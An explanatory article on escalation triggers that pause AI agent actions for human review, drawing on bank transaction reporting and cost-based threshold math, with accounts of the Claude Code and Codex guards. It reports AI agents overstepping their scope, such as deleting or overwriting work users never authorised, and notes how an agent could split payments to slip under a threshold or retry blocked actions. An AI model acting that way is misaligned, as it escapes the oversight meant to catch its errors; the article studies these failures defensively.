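# Designing automatic triggers that send high-stakes AI decisions to humans

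## Escalation triggers and the financial reports they resemble

An escalation trigger is a rule that stops an AI system before it acts and hands the decision to a person. Companies want such rules because AI agents (systems that run commands, edit files or move money) can do things that nobody can undo. An agent is of little use if a person has to approve every step, but without any approval its mistakes take effect unchecked. Triggers are meant to pick out the few actions that are worth a person's time.

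Banks have faced a similar problem for half a century. US law requires them to report some transactions to the government because of their size and others because they look suspicious, and investigators then have to find the useful reports among a very large number. This history is useful for studying how triggers go wrong, though some of its lessons apply to AI better than others.

### The path of one action

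A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to pay suppliers, issue refunds and move money between accounts. The agent reads an email containing a regular supplier's invoice for $14,200 and a new account number for the payment. It then proposes a transfer to that account.

Before any money moves, the proposal goes to a guard, which is software separate from the agent that determines whether the action runs, stops or waits for a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a simple version for coding agents. The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run at once, while a score at or above it fires the trigger and makes the action wait. If the payments guard has a threshold of 60 and scores this transfer at 82, because the account is new and the request to change it came by email, the trigger fires.

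The case now sits in a reviewer's queue. The reviewer phones the supplier on the number already on file, learns that the supplier has not changed banks, and rejects the payment. The system then records the proposal, the score, the reviewer's decision and, if it becomes known, whether that decision was right. Without these records, nobody can work out how often the trigger is wrong.

Developers already use guards that sit in the path like this. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes one for the company's coding agent, where a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) reviews each command before it runs. By default, the agent used to ask the user before every file write and shell command. Developers could not start a long task and walk away, so some switched the permission checks off entirely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the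 classifier has since replaced those prompts as the default on several subscription plans.

Making an AI agent pause for human review is easier than deciding when it should. Turan notes that common agent frameworks already include a pause function, and that developers usually rely on intuition to set the rule for when to use it.

### Two reports that US banks file

A financial institution must file a currency transaction report (CTR) for each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or transfer that involves more than $10,000 in cash. The rule appears in eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, part of the online text of US federal regulations. The reason for the cash makes no difference, as *Notice to Customers* explains to people whose bank has asked for identification. The notice comes from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs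 the reporting system. A rule like this is a bright-line trigger because it depends on a fact anyone can check, so two clerks looking at the same deposit should reach the same answer.

Even a fixed threshold can be unclear in some cases, though. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what filing involves. The bank first determines that a report is due, often through an automated alert. Staff then verify the identity of the person at the counter, collect details about that person and anyone they are acting for, and file electronically with FinCEN. Since 1987, banks have also had to treat multiple transactions as one if they know the transactions were by or for the same person and either the cash going in or the cash going out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Some filers told GAO that these requirements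 were unclear.

A bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) based on its judgement of a transaction. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a report if the transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to dodge a reporting rule. The same applies if the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after looking into it. So the same $6,000 transfer may be routine for a car dealer and reportable for a student. This is a judgement trigger, one that fires when a person or a model finds a case risky or suspicious, and two careful bank officers can disagree about it. The score of 82 in the payments example is also a judgement trigger, with the judgement made by a model. If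 the company instead stopped every payment above $10,000, it would have a bright-line trigger.

Both reports go into a FinCEN database that federal, state and local investigators can search. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal law enforcement agencies. More than 72% said they had used such reports between 2015 and 2018, most often to find new suspects or widen an existing case. But investigators open only a small share of all CTRs.

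When a threshold is published, people can also arrange to stay under it. Splitting transactions so that each falls below a reporting threshold is called structuring, and FinCEN's leaflet gives examples. John sells his truck for $15,000 in cash, deposits $7,500 in the morning, and deposits the other $7,500 with a different employee later that day. Jane needs $18,000 for her wood-carving business, so she cashes a $9,000 check on Monday and another on Tuesday.

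These two cases test different parts of the system, though they look alike. John's deposits exceed $10,000 in one day, so a bank that adds them up will still file a CTR. Daily totals won't catch Jane, who never passes $10,000 on any one day. Only a judgement trigger can catch her, such as the SAR rule, which covers transactions designed to evade reporting.

John and Jane have both committed a crime, even though nothing suggests that their money was obtained illegally. The offence in U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* is splitting transactions in order to evade the reporting rules, and it carries up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Someone who happens to deposit $9,500 has done nothing wrong, and banks do not have to treat such a deposit as suspicious. Under guidance from NCUA (2025), the federal supervisor of credit unions,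 an amount near the threshold does not by itself require a SAR when nothing else points to evasion.

### How far the likeness goes

The parts of the financial system line up fairly well with the parts of an AI system that has a guard.

| In finance | In an AI system | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The agent, or the user instructing it | Starts the transaction or action |
| Bank | The guard | Checks it against the triggers |
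| CTR or SAR | The escalation | Carries the case to a person |
| Investigator | The reviewer | Reads the case and acts on it |
| Regulator | The company that deploys the AI | Sets the triggers and checks compliance |

An agent could also do something like structuring. If the company's rule stopped every payment above $10,000, it could settle the $14,200 invoice in two payments of $7,100. It might do so without anything like John's motive, just because the large payment stalled and two small ones went through. The law against structuring depends on a person's purpose, so it is an awkward model for an escalation trigger.

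The biggest difference between an escalation and these reports is timing. Banks have 15 days after a cash transaction to file the CTR, under eCFR's *Filing of reports*, and 30 days after first detecting suspicious facts to file a SAR (60 if they have no suspect yet). For urgent matters such as ongoing laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. But the duty to report does not hold up the money, which has usually moved long before anyone reads the form. An escalation holds the action until someone answers. It can prevent a loss that a report could only help to investigate, but a mistaken escalation also does more harm than a mistaken report, because it delays payment to an honest supplier.

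An unread CTR stays in the database, where an investigator may find it years later by searching for a name. But if nobody reads an escalation, either the payment stays frozen or the system eventually lets it through without the check it was stopped for. Low readership of financial reports is therefore evidence of waste, but it doesn't show that the unread reports were worthless, and it probably understates the harm the same neglect would do in a system that pauses actions.

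A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). But when an escalation trigger stalls an agent's payment, the agent and anyone steering it learn something about where the threshold lies.

Banks also have their own interests in what they report. A bank earns money from the customers it reports on, pays for the reporting, and answers to examiners if it reports too little. Among 11 banks that GAO studied, the direct cost of complying with these laws in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. It was around 2% of operating expenses for the three smallest banks and less than 1% for the three largest. Examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year in fiscal years 2015 to 2018. The SAR rule protects a bank from liability for filing, but failing to file can break the law, so a nervous compliance officer will probably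 lean toward filing.

The people who configure a guard may have customers to please and fines to avoid, even though the guard itself does not. Those interests end up with the deploying company, which fills the regulator's place in the table but, unlike a bank regulator, also owns the agent and profits from its speed.

Finally, a company can change its trigger thresholds much faster than regulators usually change theirs. The Treasury set the $10,000 CTR threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation; GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds for both reports and might take into account how long a bank has known the customer. Regulators can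 move faster on a small scale. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) describes an order that requires certain businesses in eight counties to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 1, 2027. A company with good records can test a new threshold on last month's actions and put it into use the same day. It can also loosen the threshold that quickly when the queue gets long, without anyone outside the company knowing.

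### Why most alerts are false

A *false alarm* is a harmless action that the guard blocks or escalates. A *miss* is a harmful action that the guard or the reviewer lets through. If the reviewer had approved the $14,200 transfer, that would have been a miss even though the trigger worked. How much these errors matter depends on the *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful before any filtering. The most important number for the reviewer is *precision*, the share of escalated cases that deserved escalation.

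All of these terms depend on someone being able to say which actions are harmful, which is sometimes doubtful. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments and label the same 125 coding actions, a set deliberately weighted toward hard cases. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real people, but one reviewer's false alarm can be another's good catch. Payments are an easier case because fraud usually comes to light eventually, and Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument for that reason.

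Now put numbers on the payments agent. It takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, so the base rate is 0.2%. Its reviewers can read 150 cases a day with care. Suppose the guard catches 93.4% of harmful actions and flags 8.5% of harmless ones, rates borrowed from what Anthropic reported for the first stage of its coding guard. Nothing guarantees that a payments guard would do equally well, but the figures are realistic enough to work with. An average day then looks like this, rounded to whole actions:

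| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard raises an alert | 19 | 848 | 867 |
| Guard lets the action run | 1 | 9,132 | 9,133 |
| All actions | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

About 19 of the 867 alerts are real, so precision is about 2.2%. A reviewer will go through roughly 45 harmless cases for each harmful one.

This can seem wrong at first, since a guard that catches 93.4% of harm sounds like a good one. The trouble is that there are 499 harmless actions for every harmful one, so a modest error rate on the harmless side swamps an excellent catch rate on the other. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of harmful actions the guard catches and *f* the share of harmless actions it flags, then

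precision = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates. Raising the catch rate to 100% would lift precision only from 2.2% to 2.3%, whereas halving the false alarm rate would nearly double it. If 5% of the agent's actions were harmful instead of 0.2%, the same guard would have a precision of about 37%. Precision depends on both the guard and the stream of actions it monitors, so a figure measured on one stream can be badly misleading for another.

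Overall accuracy doesn't help either. This guard classifies about 91.5% of actions correctly, but a guard that never fired would score 99.8% while letting through all 20 harmful payments.

The guard is still useful, because about one in 46 of its alerts flags a harmful action, compared with about one in 500 of the day's 10,000 actions overall. But 867 alerts take nearly six days to read carefully, and that many arrive every day. If the reviewers draw their 150 at random from the alerts, they will see about three of the 19 harmful payments. The other 16 or so will be among the 717 alerts nobody has opened, and the company must either hold all of those payments or release them unread.

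## What can set off an escalation

The payments guard described so far has one trigger, a risk score, which raises 867 alerts a day for reviewers who can read 150. The company could also stop actions for other reasons. The table lists nine possible triggers, with examples from the payments agent.

| Trigger | Input | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount or action type | A plain fact about the action | Every payment above $10,000 | A fraudulent payment of $9,000 |
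| Irreversibility | Whether anyone could undo the action | A transfer to an outside bank | A wrong change to a supplier's record that nobody notices in time |
| Low confidence | A model's estimate that its answer is right | An invoice the agent can't match to an order | A forged invoice that looks perfect |
| Risk score | The action and its context | A new account together with an emailed request to use it | Harm that depends on facts the classifier never receives |
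| Disagreement | The verdicts of several models on one action | Borderline cases that one model would have passed | Mistakes the models share |
| Novelty | A record of past actions | The first payment to a new account | Overbilling by a familiar supplier |
| Repeated blocks | A count of recent refusals | An agent that keeps retrying a blocked payment | A harmful payment that passes the first time |
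| The agent's own request | A message from the agent | A conflict the agent has noticed | Anything it has overlooked or conceals |
| Random selection | A random number | A fixed share of everything, including harms nobody foresaw | Most of any rare harm |

If any one trigger can stop a payment, each new trigger adds alerts. The company could instead require two triggers at once, such as a large amount and a new account. That shortens the review queue, but a bad payment then gets through unless it sets off both.

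### How the triggers work in practice

Rules based on the amount involved or the type of action take little computation and are easy to check. In Claude Code, a user can write an "ask rule" for a type of action, such as pushing code to a shared repository. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode then approves that action automatically, not even the mode that switches off nearly every other check.

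The hard part of designing a trigger is choosing a fact that tracks the harm. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command starting with "python" outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. A Python script can do almost anything, so the first word of the command is a poor guide to its danger.

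Irreversible actions are rare in ordinary agent work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to label 998,481 tool calls (requests by a model to run a command or use an outside service), and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, if an agent took 10,000 actions a day, a trigger for irreversible actions would send 80 to a person, which the reviewers could manage. The trigger is less useful for the payments agent, because much of its work is making transfers that the company can't easily reverse.

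Whether an action is reversible can also depend on circumstances. Resetting a code repository to its last recorded version destroys work only if someone has changed files since then. Claude Code therefore now checks for such changes first and passes the result to its classifier.

A model that reviews an agent's actions can give too much weight to whether they are reversible. The reviewer model in Codex rates both the risk of an action and how clearly the user authorised it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested it on actions that went beyond limits stated in the request. It rated 30 of these as medium risk with low authorisation, yet approved 16 of them. Its written reasons for 15 of those approvals mentioned reversibility, limited scope or small scale.

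Low confidence and disagreement are both signs of uncertainty. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, with a statistical test for when an agent is stuck. In one case, the test fired at step 11 of a presentation-editing task, and the system handed the task to a stronger model, which finished it by writing a script instead of clicking through menus. A similar system could hand the task to a person instead. But triggers based on low confidence or disagreement don't help when every model is confidently wrong. How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy is a separate question.

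Models that share an input can easily share a mistake. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 models that answer questions about an action by giving probabilities instead of text. When Beno cut off very long actions after the first 16 kilobytes, ten of the models each fell from detecting 100% of the hazards to the same 65.2%. The missing part contained the evidence, so comparing the models' answers would have revealed little. This test had only 20 actions.

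Novelty triggers often fire only the first time something happens. Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent's file tools read something outside its working folders. If the user chooses to keep allowing such reads, Claude Code doesn't ask again, so approving one read also approves all later ones. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex guard, lists access to a new website among the events that call for review. A novelty trigger would have caught the $14,200 transfer, but it would also stop the first payment to every honest supplier after a change of bank.

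An agent can also ask for help itself. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that the agent give a reason from a fixed list, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. If one reason becomes more common, a tool may be missing or a policy may be unclear. When Anthropic looked at why Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Most of these requests are therefore about doing the task well, but the figures don't show whether models ask at the right moments.

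Random selection is a poor way to catch harmful actions. If 0.2% of actions are harmful, reviewers who read 150 random actions a day would find one harmful action about every three days. But random selection doesn't depend on a theory of what harm looks like, so it can give an unbiased estimate of how many harmful actions the other triggers miss. It may also discourage evasion, since nobody can predict which actions will be reviewed.

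### Bright lines and judgement

A rule that stops payments above $10,000 for human review always treats the same payment the same way. The company can count last month's payments above that amount to estimate how many cases the rule would produce, and it can tell a supplier why a payment is late. But the rule will also stop the $12,000 rent that goes to the same landlord every month, and it will let a $9,000 fraud through without review.

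A judgement trigger can tell a rent payment from a fraudulent one, but it may not give the same answer twice. Yang and colleagues recorded 24 actions in which Claude Code's agent went beyond its permitted scope. When Claude Code's classifier checked those actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Gomes and McPeak, who built a similar guard for the coding tool Cursor, call this inconsistency "flapping" in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. When their guard gave mixed answers on a case, such as allowing it six times and blocking it four, the cause was usually a policy or prompt that left too much open to interpretation.

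Other results fit that diagnosis. Beno first gave the models one-sentence rules, such as a description of permanently deleting data. The eight best models detected 85–90% of hazards but interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions. Beno then added written examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. One model, Jev 1.14, improved its hazard detection from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno's company makes a guard of this kind and the test cases were synthetic, but nearly every model improved.

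Yang and colleagues found something similar in three commercial coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code). Of the 143 out-of-scope actions they collected, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without mentioning that some belong to a colleague. When the researchers added a sentence stating whose files they were, which environment they were in and which project they were for, the guards' miss rates on those out-of-scope actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. Switching to a stronger model without adding the sentence did not help in the same way. Codex's stronger model missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the default model.

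Moving a threshold normally reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Here both fell, because the guards had new information. These figures are probably close to the best case, since the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key and a real company's policy will have gaps. Still, much of what looks like poor judgement in a guard seems to come from rules that nobody wrote down. If the payments company's policy is to change bank details only after a phone call, it should include that rule in the guard's instructions.

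Companies can combine fixed rules with a classifier, applying the rules first. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the rules that forbid an action or require a prompt to the user apply before the classifier runs. A user can also type "don't push" in the conversation, and the classifier will treat that as a reason to block a push. But the classifier looks for the instruction in the conversation each time, and the message can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

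### Inside Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode, a setting in which a classifier takes over most of the user's approvals. When an action matches one of the user's own rules, Claude Code usually follows that rule. Otherwise, it allows any tool on a fixed list of those that can't change anything, such as tools for reading and searching files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, on the theory that developers can review and undo them later with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. In any such design, a trigger covers only the channels its builders attach it to, as Ji, Li and colleagues demonstrated in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent stress test of auto mode.

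The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter outputs yes or no in a single token (a word or piece of a word), under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same input with instructions to reason carefully before answering. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slower check runs only on the few it flags.

In March 2026, the classifier's instructions included more than twenty rules about what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and getting around review. The classifier also has to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

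The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations. An agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion earlier. If the classifier received that claim, it could count it as evidence, even though the claim comes from the system under review.

Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls from the classifier's input, because attackers can plant instructions in web pages and files. If a file contains an instruction to post passwords to some address, the classifier can block the post without reading the file. When Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions,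 but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

If the agent cancels a job by a number the user never mentioned, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Yang and colleagues tested several models on job cancellations, using requests that stated the user's limits. The models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. No attacker had planted text in those results, so the experiment doesn't measure how much protection a guard gains by leaving them out. OpenAI's reviewer model for Codex does read tool results, along with the agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning.

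Under Anthropic's approach, the payments guard would not receive the invoice email or the agent's summary of it. The guard would still need the supplier's existing account number, which the company could provide from its own records.

In Claude Code's auto mode, repeated blocks set off an escalation. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier blocks a safe action by mistake, the agent usually has to retry only once, and the user doesn't have to step in.

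Very few cases reach a person under such a system. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed to leave the sandbox and went to the reviewer model. The reviewer denied seven requests. The agent found another way in four of those cases, and the other three reached the user. OpenAI also has Codex stop its current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

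Anthropic has kept the limits of three consecutive blocks and twenty blocks per session, and users can't change them. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session total. When no user was present, Claude Code used to end the run on reaching a limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, so an unattended agent can go on proposing blocked actions with no one there to notice.

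The classifier now runs on a newer model by default and reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Anthropic has added "hard denies" for actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. Auto mode has spread beyond the plans where it first became the default, a change Anthropic made after tests that included a study of 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in general.

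### What the second stage gains and loses

In March 2026 Anthropic reported error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The false alarm figures come from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The 52 overeager actions came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be quite different. The last column covers 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

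The second stage reviews only the actions that the fast filter flags, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the filter missed, and it can mistakenly clear one that the filter flagged. But it removes about 95% of the false alarms.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the shared history of the code, which the user never asked for. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefit outweighed the problems it caused elsewhere.

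The payments agent could run into the same problem. Suppose a manager writes "please pay everything that's due this week". The guard may correctly mark the new account number as a warning sign but still allow the $14,200 transfer because the manager asked for the supplier to be paid. The manager agreed to the payment without knowing about the new account.

Clearer instructions may keep agents from overstepping before the guard is involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared pairs of tasks with and without a statement of what the user consented to. Removing that statement raised the share of Claude Code runs with overeager behaviour from 0% to 17.1%. When Yang and colleagues had each of the three agents rerun the same 128 tasks with the limits spelled out, none proposed an action outside them.

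### Two stages on the payments agent

If the payments guard used both stages and had Anthropic's rates, it would catch 83% of the 20 harmful actions and flag 0.4% of the 9,980 harmless ones. In this example, every action that both stages flag goes to a reviewer instead of back to the agent.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard raises an alert | 17 | 40 | 57 |
| Guard lets the action run | 3 | 9,940 | 9,943 |
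| All actions | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The queue shrinks from 867 alerts a day to about 57, and the share that are real rises from 2.2% to about 29%. The guard now misses about three harmful payments a day instead of one, but reviewers can read every alert and see all 17 harmful payments it flags. With the fast filter alone, they got to only about three of the 19 it flagged. Shortening the queue enough for reviewers to finish it can therefore prevent more harm, even if the guard misses more harmful payments.

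These rates come from coding, and a payments guard could do worse. If it missed 34% of harmful payments instead of 17%, the reviewers would still see about 13 harmful payments a day. A higher false alarm rate would be harder to absorb. If the guard flagged 2% of harmless payments instead of 0.4%, it would raise about 216 alerts a day, and the reviewers would fall behind again. They can keep up only if it flags fewer than about 1.3% of harmless payments.

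## Setting a threshold from the costs of error and review

The two-stage guard raises 57 alerts a day. The reviewers can handle that many, but a different number might be better. The company can change the number by moving the threshold, and the best threshold depends on the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake.

### The basic rule

Suppose a review costs c_l (the *l* is for labour) and a wrong action costs c_w if it runs. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is right, which for the payments agent means harmless. Letting the action run costs nothing if it is right and c_w if it is wrong, so the average cost is (1 − *p*) × c_w. Sending it to a person costs c_l either way, assuming for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Review is therefore cheaper when c_l < (1 − *p*) × c_w, which rearranges to

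escalate if *p* < 1 − c_l/c_w.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the probabilities are accurate.

Say a review takes $5 of an employee's time. If a mistake costs $20, the threshold is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. If a mistake costs $500, the threshold is 99%. So the company should review a $500 payment even when it is 98% likely to be fine, because a 2% chance of losing $500 is an expected loss of $10.

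To use the rule, the company has to turn the guard's output into a probability, because a risk score of 82 does not mean an 82% chance of harm. When the payments company used only the fast filter, about 2.2% of the alerts were real, so the average alert was 97.8% likely to be harmless. That is below the 99% threshold for a $500 mistake, so the alerts were worth reviewing on average, if the company had enough reviewers. Among the actions the filter let through, about one in 9,000 was harmful, so reviewing one would cost $5 and save about five cents on average.

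### When the probabilities are off

A guard is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. For example, about 95% of the payments it rates 95% likely to be harmless should be harmless. If a guard overstates every probability by the same amount, its effective threshold drops by that amount. A guard that has a threshold of 99% and overstates by three percentage points escalates only the payments whose true probability of being harmless is below 96%.

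The same three-point overconfidence does more damage when mistakes are expensive. If a mistake costs $500, the guard skips a $5 review on a payment that is really 96% likely to be right, even though the expected loss is $20. If a mistake costs $20, the bias lowers the effective threshold from 75% to 72%, and the expected loss on a payment that should have been reviewed exceeds the cost of review by at most 60 cents. Underconfidence can be just as disruptive at high thresholds. A guard that understates its probabilities by more than one point never reaches the 99% required when a mistake costs $500, so it escalates every payment.

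Developers often train classifiers on data with a far higher share of harmful examples than real traffic, which inflates the classifiers' estimates of harm. This bias is fairly easy to correct with a formula that Elkan (2001) proves in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which converts probabilities from one base rate to another. Suppose half the training examples were harmful and the guard gives a payment a 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. The payments agent takes 499 harmless actions for every harmful one, so the corrected odds are 9 to 499, or a chance of about 1.8%. The correction assumes that harmful payments look the same in the training data as in real traffic and that only their share differs.

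### When reviewers miss things

Real reviewers let some errors through. If they catch a share *h* of the wrong actions they see, the company pays for the review and still bears the rest of the expected loss, which is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*) × c_w. The review then saves only *h* × (1 − *p*) × c_w, and the rule becomes

escalate if *p* < 1 − c_l/(*h* × c_w).

Suppose *h* is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught. If a mistake costs $500, the threshold falls from 99% to about 93%. If a mistake costs $20, even a payment that is certain to be wrong isn't worth reviewing, because the review would save $2.72 on average and cost $5. At this catch rate, a $5 review is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about $37.

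For the payments guard, this means that the fast filter's alerts are now worth reviewing. Each has a 2.2% chance of being real, which is above the threshold, and reviewing one saves about $1.50 on average. The two-stage guard's alerts are still worth reviewing, since about 29% of them are real and each review saves about $20.

When reviewers miss many errors, fewer payments are worth escalating, but the payments that skip review are still just as risky. A payment that is 95% likely to be right has an expected loss of $25, of which a $5 review would recover only $3.40. The company may gain more by helping its reviewers catch more errors than by adjusting the threshold.

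The corrected rule still leaves out the harmless payments that reviewers refuse by mistake. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, count these errors too, with a single error rate for harmful and harmless cases. It is more realistic to separate them. If reviewers refuse a share *r* of harmless actions, and each refusal costs c_r, the rule is

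escalate if *p* < (*h* × c_w − c_l) / (*h* × c_w + *r* × c_r).

If reviewers refuse 5% of harmless payments, and each refusal costs $50 in late fees and lost goodwill from suppliers, the threshold falls again, from about 93% to 89%.

The company could also refuse a payment without asking anyone. Medicine has a similar three-way choice, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* traces to Pauker and Kassirer. When the only available test is imperfect, a doctor should rule out the disease without testing if it is unlikely enough, treat without testing if it is likely enough, and test only in between. With the invented costs above and reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors, the payments company has no such middle range. Its cheapest policy is to run every payment that is at least 91% likely to be right and refuse the rest automatically. Reviewers would have to catch more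 than 16% of errors before any payment was worth sending to them. This result depends on refusals doing little harm, as is often the case for a coding agent that can look for another way to do the job.

### From rejecting to deferring

The basic rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of guessing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the system should answer only when one class has a probability above 1 − *c*. This is the same threshold as before, with costs measured in units of one error. The probabilities don't have to be precise everywhere. If *c* is 0.2, mistaking 88% for 96% does no harm, because both are above the 80% threshold. But estimation errors near the threshold do matter, and *Multiple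 Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Elkan's paper assigns a cost to each combination of what is decided and what is true, and lets those costs vary from case to case. In one example, a bank earns 2% of a legitimate card purchase and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15% and a $14,200 purchase if it is above about 2%, so it can be rational to refuse a purchase that is very probably legitimate.

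Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. If the payments company refuses an honest $14,200 invoice, it still has the money, so the cost is the late fee and the supplier's annoyance. If it pays a fraudster, it loses $14,200 and still owes the supplier.

Later research on selective prediction and learning to defer developed this idea further. In selective prediction, developers use a model only on cases where it seems reliable, aiming to use it as often as possible while keeping errors low on those cases. Learning to defer also takes into account how accurate the human is. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that when all errors are equally serious and consulting the expert is free, the best policy is to hand over a case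 if the expert is more likely than the model to be right. For example, the model should keep a case if it has a 70% chance of being right and the reviewer has a 60% chance. If experts charge for their time, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each expert's fee to the expected cost of that expert's errors. These comparisons require data on how well reviewers do on different kinds of cases, which many companies probably don't collect.

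### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold from past cases without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. To use one, the payments company would start with past actions that it has labelled harmful or harmless. For each action, it would calculate one minus the probability the guard gave to the correct label. It would then find the cutoff that 90% of those values fall below, with a small correction for sample size. For a new action, it would calculate the same value for each possible label and keep the labels whose values are at or below the cutoff. If "harmless" is the only label kept, the action would run. Otherwise, it would go to a person.

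The remaining labels will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, even if the guard's probabilities are poor. This guarantee requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same process and their order carries no information. Fraud cases may not meet this requirement, because fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Debate to Decision* that it doesn't apply to any particular case, or to accuracy among the cases a system handles alone. They had three language models debate exam questions and used a conformal rule, with a 95% target, to decide which answers needed a person. The rule flagged 81.9% of the 586 cases in which the models agreed on a wrong answer after debating. Simple confidence thresholds did about as well.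 The conformal rule's advantages were the guarantee and a short list of plausible answers for the person to consider.

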